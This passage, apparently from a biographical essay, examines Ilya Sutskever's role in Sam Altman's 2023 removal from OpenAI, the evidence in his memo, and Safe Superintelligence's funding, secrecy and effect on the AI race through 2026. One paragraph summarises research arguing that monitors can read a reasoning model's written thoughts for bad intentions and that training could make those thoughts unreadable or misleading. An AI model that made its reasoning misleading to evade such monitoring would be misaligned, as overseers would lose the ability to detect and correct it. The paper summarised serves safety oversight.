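Sutskever has given the same explanation each time he has testified. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he told the court, as quoted in Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*. He called the move a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw.

The danger that OpenAI would collapse was real, because nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave and a rich company was ready to hire them. Murati told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). But she and Sutskever are both defending decisions that helped decide the outcome. Toner said in a deposition that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and did not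 realise that she was the wind. Much the same could be said of Sutskever, because undecided staff could see from his signature that even the man who had fired Altman now wanted him back.

The directors also disagreed about whether the company's survival should decide the matter. Sutskever recalled that executives told the board that destroying OpenAI would not be consistent with its mission, and that Toner replied that it could be. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

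Sutskever also testified that the board discussed a proposal that weekend for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, but the talks ended quickly over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and says he wanted OpenAI to stay independent. When a lawyer asked why, he answered, "I just didn't want to." He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner disputes his account, and Mowshowitz, who wrote about the deposition when it became public, finds her denial highly credible.

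His two decisions were consistent. He wanted Altman gone, but he wanted OpenAI to survive even more, and he had not expected to have to choose. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* quotes him telling the court that he felt he had put his life into the company. Such loyalty is understandable, but it is a rather weak motive for someone who believed the company was building the most dangerous technology in history.

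His public statements are harder to excuse. He expressed regret and gave no reasons, and many people concluded that he had no evidence against Altman. He could have written that he stood by his complaints but would accept Altman's return to save the company. Mowshowitz blames both Sutskever and Murati for refusing to explain themselves and then losing their nerve. He thinks the removal would have succeeded if they had been open from the start. Nobody can test that, but their silence left staff to choose between a popular chief executive and an accusation without details.

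Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the court that the firing was "amateur city" and that he never got a clear account of what Altman had been less than candid about. Nadella had a huge investment to protect, but Sutskever partly agreed with him. Sutskever said in the deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and he added at trial that the board had taken poor legal advice. That criticism also applies to Sutskever, who had been a director for years and had been thinking about removing Altman since before the others knew about his concerns.

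### The evidence in the memo

Most or all of the memo's screenshots and several of its accusations came from Murati. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Murati had also told him that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, and that Altman had misreported the view of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, on whether a new model needed a safety review. Sutskever did not check these claims with Lightcap, Brockman or Kwon. "It didn't occur to me," he said, adding that he had fully believed Murati.

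In the memo, Sutskever had suggested that the directors might want to speak to some of the people he named, but he did not know whether any director had done so. This was careless for an accusation of dishonesty against the head of a company then worth tens of billions of dollars. He came close to saying so when he testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He also said that no facts learned since had changed his view. However, the question was about the safety review, and he had just admitted that he never really knew Altman's position on it, so his answer is not a defence of the whole memo.

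Murati has since repeated some of her accusations under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman undermined her, set executives against one another and falsely told her that the legal department had cleared a model to skip the review. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes her as saying her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Her testimony shows that Sutskever had not invented or distorted what she told him, but it does not independently corroborate those accusations, because she was his source for them.

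Better support comes from what other people experienced directly. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. In deposition extracts published by Heath in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, McCauley listed six incidents that contributed to the board's decision. She relied on screenshots for the claim about legal clearance, but other incidents involved Altman's dealings with the board. He had not told the directors before releasing ChatGPT, and he had falsely claimed that McCauley said Toner should obviously leave the board.

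Sutskever also doubted Altman long before Murati's screenshots. In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were arguing over who should control a planned profit-making company, he wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute control over AGI. He told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and wondered how his political goals fitted in. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" he asked. The email became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit. It concerns Altman's motives more than his honesty, and Sutskever kept working under him for years afterwards. Even so, the email makes it hard to believe that Murati talked Sutskever into distrusting Altman.

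Altman denies the charge. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he told the court there had been "misunderstandings", that he was not trying to deceive the board, and that his removal was an "incredible betrayal". Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to the deposition by predicting that history would find Altman no more flawed than anyone else. Still, several former colleagues have now described the same habit under oath, so the memo's main claim looks stronger than it did in 2023, even though Sutskever investigated it badly.

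### Toner's seat, the shares and the farewell

OpenAI's lawyer also asked Sutskever about an article Toner published in October 2023, which criticised OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and discussed her departure with Altman. He said that "at least at one point" he supported removing her or asking her to leave, though within weeks he was relying on her vote against Altman.

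The two positions are compatible, though they can look like scheming on both sides of the board. Sutskever could believe both that a colleague had embarrassed the company and that its chief executive was a liar. Given McCauley's testimony, Altman may also have given him a false idea of how much support there was for removing her. Sutskever did not offer that excuse in the deposition, and he could not remember the details of his conversation with Altman.

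Sutskever's financial stake raises a more serious question. Heath calculated from text messages between Lightcap, Altman and Nadella that Sutskever held about $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman. Lightcap estimated that paying staff for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's, so it was uncertain whether Sutskever would have got anything if everyone else had moved to Microsoft. His stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

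Sutskever said that he "was not concerned" about losing his shares that weekend. His defenders can point out that firing Altman put his fortune at risk, but he had not foreseen a revolt and so may not have seen that risk. By Monday the risk was obvious, and saving the company also saved his stake, so the evidence doesn't establish how much each motivated him. In his favour, he repeated the accusation of lying in 2025 and 2026, when he was still one of OpenAI's largest individual shareholders and believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

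The farewell message is the hardest part of his record to defend. He had told the directors that Altman's behaviour was creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI, but six months later he said publicly that he was confident safe AGI would be developed under Altman. Altman had apparently not changed, and Sutskever had lost his board seat and his part in the Superalignment team's work.

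Departing executives often write polite notes, and Sutskever had a financial reason to avoid a quarrel. Days after he left, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been telling departing employees that they could lose their vested shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. It isn't publicly known whether Sutskever signed such an agreement, but a promise not to criticise would not have required him to offer praise, and a simple thank-you would have been polite enough. The opinion of OpenAI's departing chief scientist was one of the few ways outsiders could judge whether the company was safe, and judging by his own testimony, he probably gave them a false impression.

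### Was it about safety?

The public explanation was brief, and Sutskever was known to be working on superintelligence, so people guessed that he had seen something terrifying in the laboratory. Fortune (2023) reported that month that Musk wanted to know what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman. "What did Ilya see?" became a running joke online, though many people meant it seriously. News reports about Q*, an OpenAI project that could solve school mathematics problems, encouraged the speculation. Some of the sources said that researchers had written to the board about Q* before the firing, but another denied that the directors ever received such a letter.

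Q* was real and part of the early work on OpenAI's reasoning models, which Sutskever knew well. But the sworn evidence does not connect it to Altman's removal. Sutskever had wanted Altman out for at least a year, and he acted when he had the votes. The memo's headings, as the lawyers read them out, concern lying, retaliation and "Pitting People Against Each Other". Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Shear said during the crisis that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the new board, blamed a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

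Mowshowitz likewise calls the affair a fight about "ordinary business issues". That is mostly right, but it leaves out what some of the alleged lies were about. Four of McCauley's six incidents involved safety oversight. Altman had stalled over adding an AI safety expert to the board of directors. One of the experts considered, Paul Christiano, did not join it until 2026. Altman had also said that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three improvements to GPT-4, and McCauley agreed that this contributed to the decision to remove him. He had not told the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the safety board's review. The fourth incident concerned the supposed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo.

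Sutskever himself connected the dispute to safety at trial, saying that executives who "don't have the correct information" cannot reach any grand goal, including safe AGI. A safety review works only if the people running it hear the truth about what the company is releasing. The dispute was about safety in that limited sense. He did not claim that a particular model was dangerous or that OpenAI should slow down.

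In October 2024, on the day he won the Nobel Prize in Physics, Geoffrey Hinton said he was "particularly proud" that one of his students had fired Altman, who in Hinton's opinion cared less about safety than about profit. The remark drew much attention to the view that Altman was removed over safety. But Hinton was not at OpenAI and was speaking of a student he admired, so his remark is better evidence of Sutskever's reputation than of his reasons for voting to remove Altman. Hinton was also praising a vote that Sutskever had publicly regretted within three days.

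### Who governs an AI company?

In June 2023 Altman had told an interviewer that it was important that the board could fire him. The events of November showed that this power gave the board little control on its own. The staff could leave, and Microsoft, which had no board seat, could hire them all. Many employees also had money at stake, because a pending sale of employee shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Nadella told the court that he had never demanded Altman's return, but acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible new directors and rejected at least two. He described this as giving suggestions.

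Many in the technology industry blamed Altman's removal on effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Toner and McCauley both had links to it, and for a while people associated "safety" in the boardroom with recklessness. Mowshowitz calls this scapegoating, and the deposition supports him, since Sutskever and Murati supplied the complaints. Toner and McCauley drew the opposite lesson, concluding in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments had to step in. Their experience is a strong argument against relying on a company's board alone, though a board that had explained itself might have done better.

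The trial of Musk's lawsuit revived the questions of whether Altman had lied to his board and whether Sutskever had been right to remove him or to bring him back, but the jurors made no finding on them. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported that the jury was advisory and had two claims to consider, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported that the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the case. During the hearings, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* observed that neither side had offered a reassuring account of how to govern AI.

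Sutskever did not offer one either. In the deposition, which he gave while running an AI company of his own, he said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing that person will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for anyone like a saint to get the job.

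## Safe Superintelligence and the charge of speeding up the race (from June 2024)

On 19 June 2024, five weeks after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever announced his own company, Safe Superintelligence. In his 2025 deposition, he said he left because he had "a big new vision" that felt more suitable for a new company. Jan Leike, by contrast, had complained about safety when he left OpenAI.

His co-founders at Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) were Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher.

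### One goal and one product

In a short statement on their website, the founders of Safe Superintelligence promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They called the plan a "straight shot" because they would release nothing before then, which they said would protect the work from product cycles and short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever told Bloomberg in June 2024 that he meant safe as in nuclear safety, not as in "trust and safety", the industry's term for keeping abuse off a website.

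The part of the statement that critics find hardest to accept is SSI's plan to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always ...". Researchers can measure capability with tests, but they have no agreed way to measure the safety of a system that outwits its testers. SSI has not said how it would know that safety was ahead, or who would stop the work if it wasn't. Less than a year before the statement, Sutskever and Leike had written that nobody knew how to control a superintelligence.

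Sutskever partly explained the technical idea in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), an interview published that November. He said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. A model can pass very hard programming tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and later bring back the first. By contrast, a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever thinks some principle of learning accounts for the difference, and said he had "a lot of opinions" about it that he couldn't discuss.

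He suggested that unreliable generalization could also be a problem for alignment, since a model that learns human values in a fragile way may misapply them when circumstances change. If he is right, one discovery could make AI both more capable and easier to align, which would justify SSI's policy of working on safety and capabilities "in tandem". But a model that generalizes well could still learn the wrong values, and it would be a much more capable learner either way. As far as outsiders can tell, SSI's safety research is also capabilities research.

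### Eight billion dollars and no publications

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Meta then tried to buy SSI. Sutskever refused, but Gross, the chief executive, left for Meta. In a message reproduced in SSI's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever announced that he was now chief executive and Levy president, and assured staff and investors that "we know what to do". Four months later he sounded less sure, telling Patel that he had some promising ideas and wanted to find out whether they were right, and calling the company "an attempt".

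On 27 July 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced an investment in SSI. Neither company disclosed the sum, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) and other reports put it at $5 billion. That would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion, though SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts the total at more than $7 billion. SSI had mainly used Google's chips, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," the company wrote in a post quoted in Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

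In August Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said the company was about to launch a model. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) recorded that SSI had still released no model, product, paper or public demonstration by 14 November 2026, 29 months after its founding.

SSI also does not appear to have published a safety policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one, setting out which dangerous abilities they test for and what precautions they would take if they found them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to publish such a policy only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a company that sells nothing is exempt regardless of how much computing power it has.

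### The case against him

The charge that Sutskever speeds up the race he warns about starts with scaling. AlexNet and the GPT models led the industry to believe that bigger networks were the way forward, and Sutskever now describes the result as unhealthy. He told Patel that "scaling sucked out all the air in the room" and left a world with more companies than ideas. The AI Now Institute's complaint about people who warn of the danger while adding to it fits him well.

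OpenAI's success with that method drew rivals. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine in February 2023, Satya Nadella said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Several former OpenAI employees founded competitors. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

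SSI promises to advance capabilities as fast as possible, which plainly makes it another well-funded contender in the AI race. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, describes a world "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which no company will stop on its own. *The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, goes further. It argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "the expected outcome is human extinction", and that the builder's good intentions make little difference. Gao and the institute's researchers are criticizing the race in general, not SSI in particular.

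SSI has only about 50 employees, but it could affect the race more than its size suggests. Sutskever told Patel that if one company finds a better way to build AI, the others will at least learn that "something different is possible", and will try to work out how it was done. So SSI could speed up its rivals even if it kept its method secret. According to NVIDIA (2026), SSI has also agreed to help develop Nvidia's current and future computing platforms. Nvidia sells those platforms to SSI's competitors.

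Critics also object to the secrecy. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), wrote that "democratic decisions are impossible" if the public and policymakers don't know what AI companies are doing. He wanted the companies to disclose their training, internal use of models and safeguards. SSI discloses none of this. Its claim that safety remains ahead may be true, but outsiders must rely on Sutskever's word.

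### How much sooner because of him?

If others would have made the same advances a few months later, Sutskever did little to speed up the race. In his 2023 interview with Patel, he guessed that if he, Hinton and a few other pioneers had not been around, the deep learning revolution would have been delayed by about a year, or a modest number of years at most. Graphics cards kept getting faster, which made large networks easier to train, and he could not see how everyone would have missed the breakthrough.

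The history mostly supports him. A Swiss group had already won image-recognition contests in 2011 with neural networks trained on graphics cards. In 2014, Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues published a two-network approach to translation a few months before Sutskever published a similar one. In 2018, Google released its language model BERT four months after the first GPT.

He probably mattered most to the scaling of language models. Google had the transformer and far more computing power, yet OpenAI built GPT-3 first, because its leaders were willing to spend millions of dollars on a single training run. DeepMind had trained a larger model by the end of 2020, but it had GPT-3 to learn from. No one knows how long DeepMind would have taken to commit that much money without GPT-3 as an example.

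Sutskever seems less responsible for the public race, which began with ChatGPT. Google already had a comparable chatbot but was withholding it, so OpenAI's decision to release one mattered more than any invention. Sutskever later admitted to MIT Technology Review that he hadn't known whether ChatGPT was any good.

François Chollet, a prominent AI researcher then at Google, argued that OpenAI delayed AGI by five to ten years by ending the open publication of research and drawing everyone into language models. That claim looks much less plausible after 2026. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote in July that models were making breakthroughs in frontier mathematics and that progress "has shown no signs of slowing down".

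One or two years is therefore a reasonable guess for Sutskever's total effect before SSI, though it could easily be wrong. Whether that did much harm depends on when extra time is most useful. One commenter quoted by Mowshowitz thinks that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but that six more months now might decide the outcome because AI agents have made alignment researchers much faster. If so, Sutskever's early work did less damage than one would expect from its fame, and SSI could do more because it is scaling up when time matters most.

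### Three replies

The argument that others would have scaled anyway is a good defence of Sutskever's years at Google and OpenAI but a poor defence of SSI, because he says the company differs from its rivals mainly in its technical approach. If the approach is as unusual as he says, nobody else is about to try it, and success would bring superintelligence closer. If rivals are already working on the same ideas, SSI adds little danger but also has less reason to exist. Outsiders can't tell which is true without knowing what the approach is.

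Another defence is that safety researchers need frontier models, because methods that work on small ones may fail on large ones. The evidence for this is fairly strong. For example, the label-correcting method from Wen and colleagues' experiment failed to carry over to a commercial model. But this need justifies building powerful models only if somebody uses them for safety research and shares what they learn. SSI has published no safety results and has not said what share of its computing power goes to safety. People have good reason to ask about that share, because OpenAI promised 20% to its Superalignment team and did not keep the promise.

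Sutskever has left open the possibility of publishing safety work while keeping the rest private, according to FutureSearch. That would be sensible, since nobody except perhaps SSI benefits from keeping safety work secret, whereas secrecy about how to make AI more capable may slow the race down, as he argued in his 2016 email to Musk.

Sutskever's favourite defence is that a company without products can stay out of what he calls the "rat race". Leike's complaint about "shiny products" at OpenAI lends this some support. However, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were pressing him to show progress towards a product. The report cites no sources and repeats the launch rumour, so it deserves little weight. Still, investors who have put in billions presumably want a return, and SSI has not disclosed what rights they have or who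 could overrule its chief executive.

The "rat race" defence also addresses only the pressure to sell products. A company can race to build a dangerous system without releasing it, and many researchers now worry most about AI being used inside laboratories to improve other AI.

### What changed by November 2025

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever said "Maybe". He said the company might change course because superintelligence could take a long time and because there was value in having the most powerful AI "out there impacting the world". He guessed it would take 5 to 20 years to get an AI that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people. He said he would release the system gradually even with a straight shot. He now imagined it as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, so it would do much of its learning after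 release.

Sutskever had come to think that people cannot take future AI seriously until they see it. He said that reading an essay about a powerful AI was "incomparable" with watching one work, and he thought even most AI researchers failed to imagine what was coming. Patel added that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, found faults and fixed them, and he saw no reason why AI should be different.

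Sutskever had changed his mind about the founding plan and said so, though he hedged about whether this would alter what SSI did. A year later, the company had still shown the public nothing. In the Nvidia announcement, it again described itself as a "straight-shot SSI lab" with one product.

He also predicted that as AI came to feel powerful, companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety and fierce competitors would start working together on it. He cited a first small step that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The prediction has held up well, given how many rivals backed calls for coordination in 2026. His forecast that the industry's current methods would "go some distance and then peter out" has held up less well so far, though he allowed that they would keep improving for a while.

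Sutskever proposed building an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thought this might be easier than making an AI care about humans alone, because the AI would be sentient too. He suggested that people feel some empathy for animals because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, and that an AI might do the same.

Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them. An AI that cared about all sentient life equally could then have good reason to put AIs' interests ahead of ours, and it would be doing exactly what its makers had asked. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life was possibly "not the best criterion" and offered it as one idea for a short list. He added that it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, perhaps by some kind of agreement, but he did not know how. The cap would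 limit the damage if the AI's values turned out bad, but it does not answer Patel's point about whose interests should come first.

### His words and SSI's conduct

In July 2025 Sutskever was one of four experts who endorsed *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several laboratories and institutes. Korbak and colleagues argue that monitors can look for signs of bad intentions in what reasoning models write before they answer. New training methods could make this written reasoning unreadable or misleading, so they want developers to measure how well their models can be monitored and to publish the results. SSI has published no such results, but it has also released no model, and nobody outside the company knows whether its systems reason in words.

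*Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026, the day after SSI announced its tenfold increase in computing power. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses that they wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording was still "softpedaling" the danger.

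Sutskever signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) as SSI's chief executive. He probably signed slightly later than the first group, since he is not among the leading names in a copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). In his comment, he wrote that the power of future AI would require "unprecedented measures, such as the ones described here". He thought the effort could work only if it was international, and warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

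Signing the statement while buying far more computing power is not hypocrisy, since the signatories' point was that competition stops any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem. But every company in the race can use that excuse, and Sutskever gave up nothing by signing. His commitment will be tested if governments build the tools and ask SSI to accept limits.

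In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed. Sutskever does not seem to have responded in public, but he rarely comments on anything, so his silence is no evidence that he disagreed. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of November Altman and Greg Brockman wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI systems may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. Sutskever had suggested a similar cap a year earlier, though nothing shows that they got the idea from him.

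On 3 December the White House named six companies that had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), listed them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not SSI. SSI is far smaller than those companies and has no model in public use, so it may not have been asked. Its absence doesn't show that Sutskever opposes audits.

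SSI could still hire an auditor without an invitation, and its secrecy need not prevent this. Nvidia invested only after getting what its announcement calls "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research". SSI could give independent safety experts the same access on the same confidential terms, and let them publish whether they find that safety is ahead of capabilities without revealing the method.
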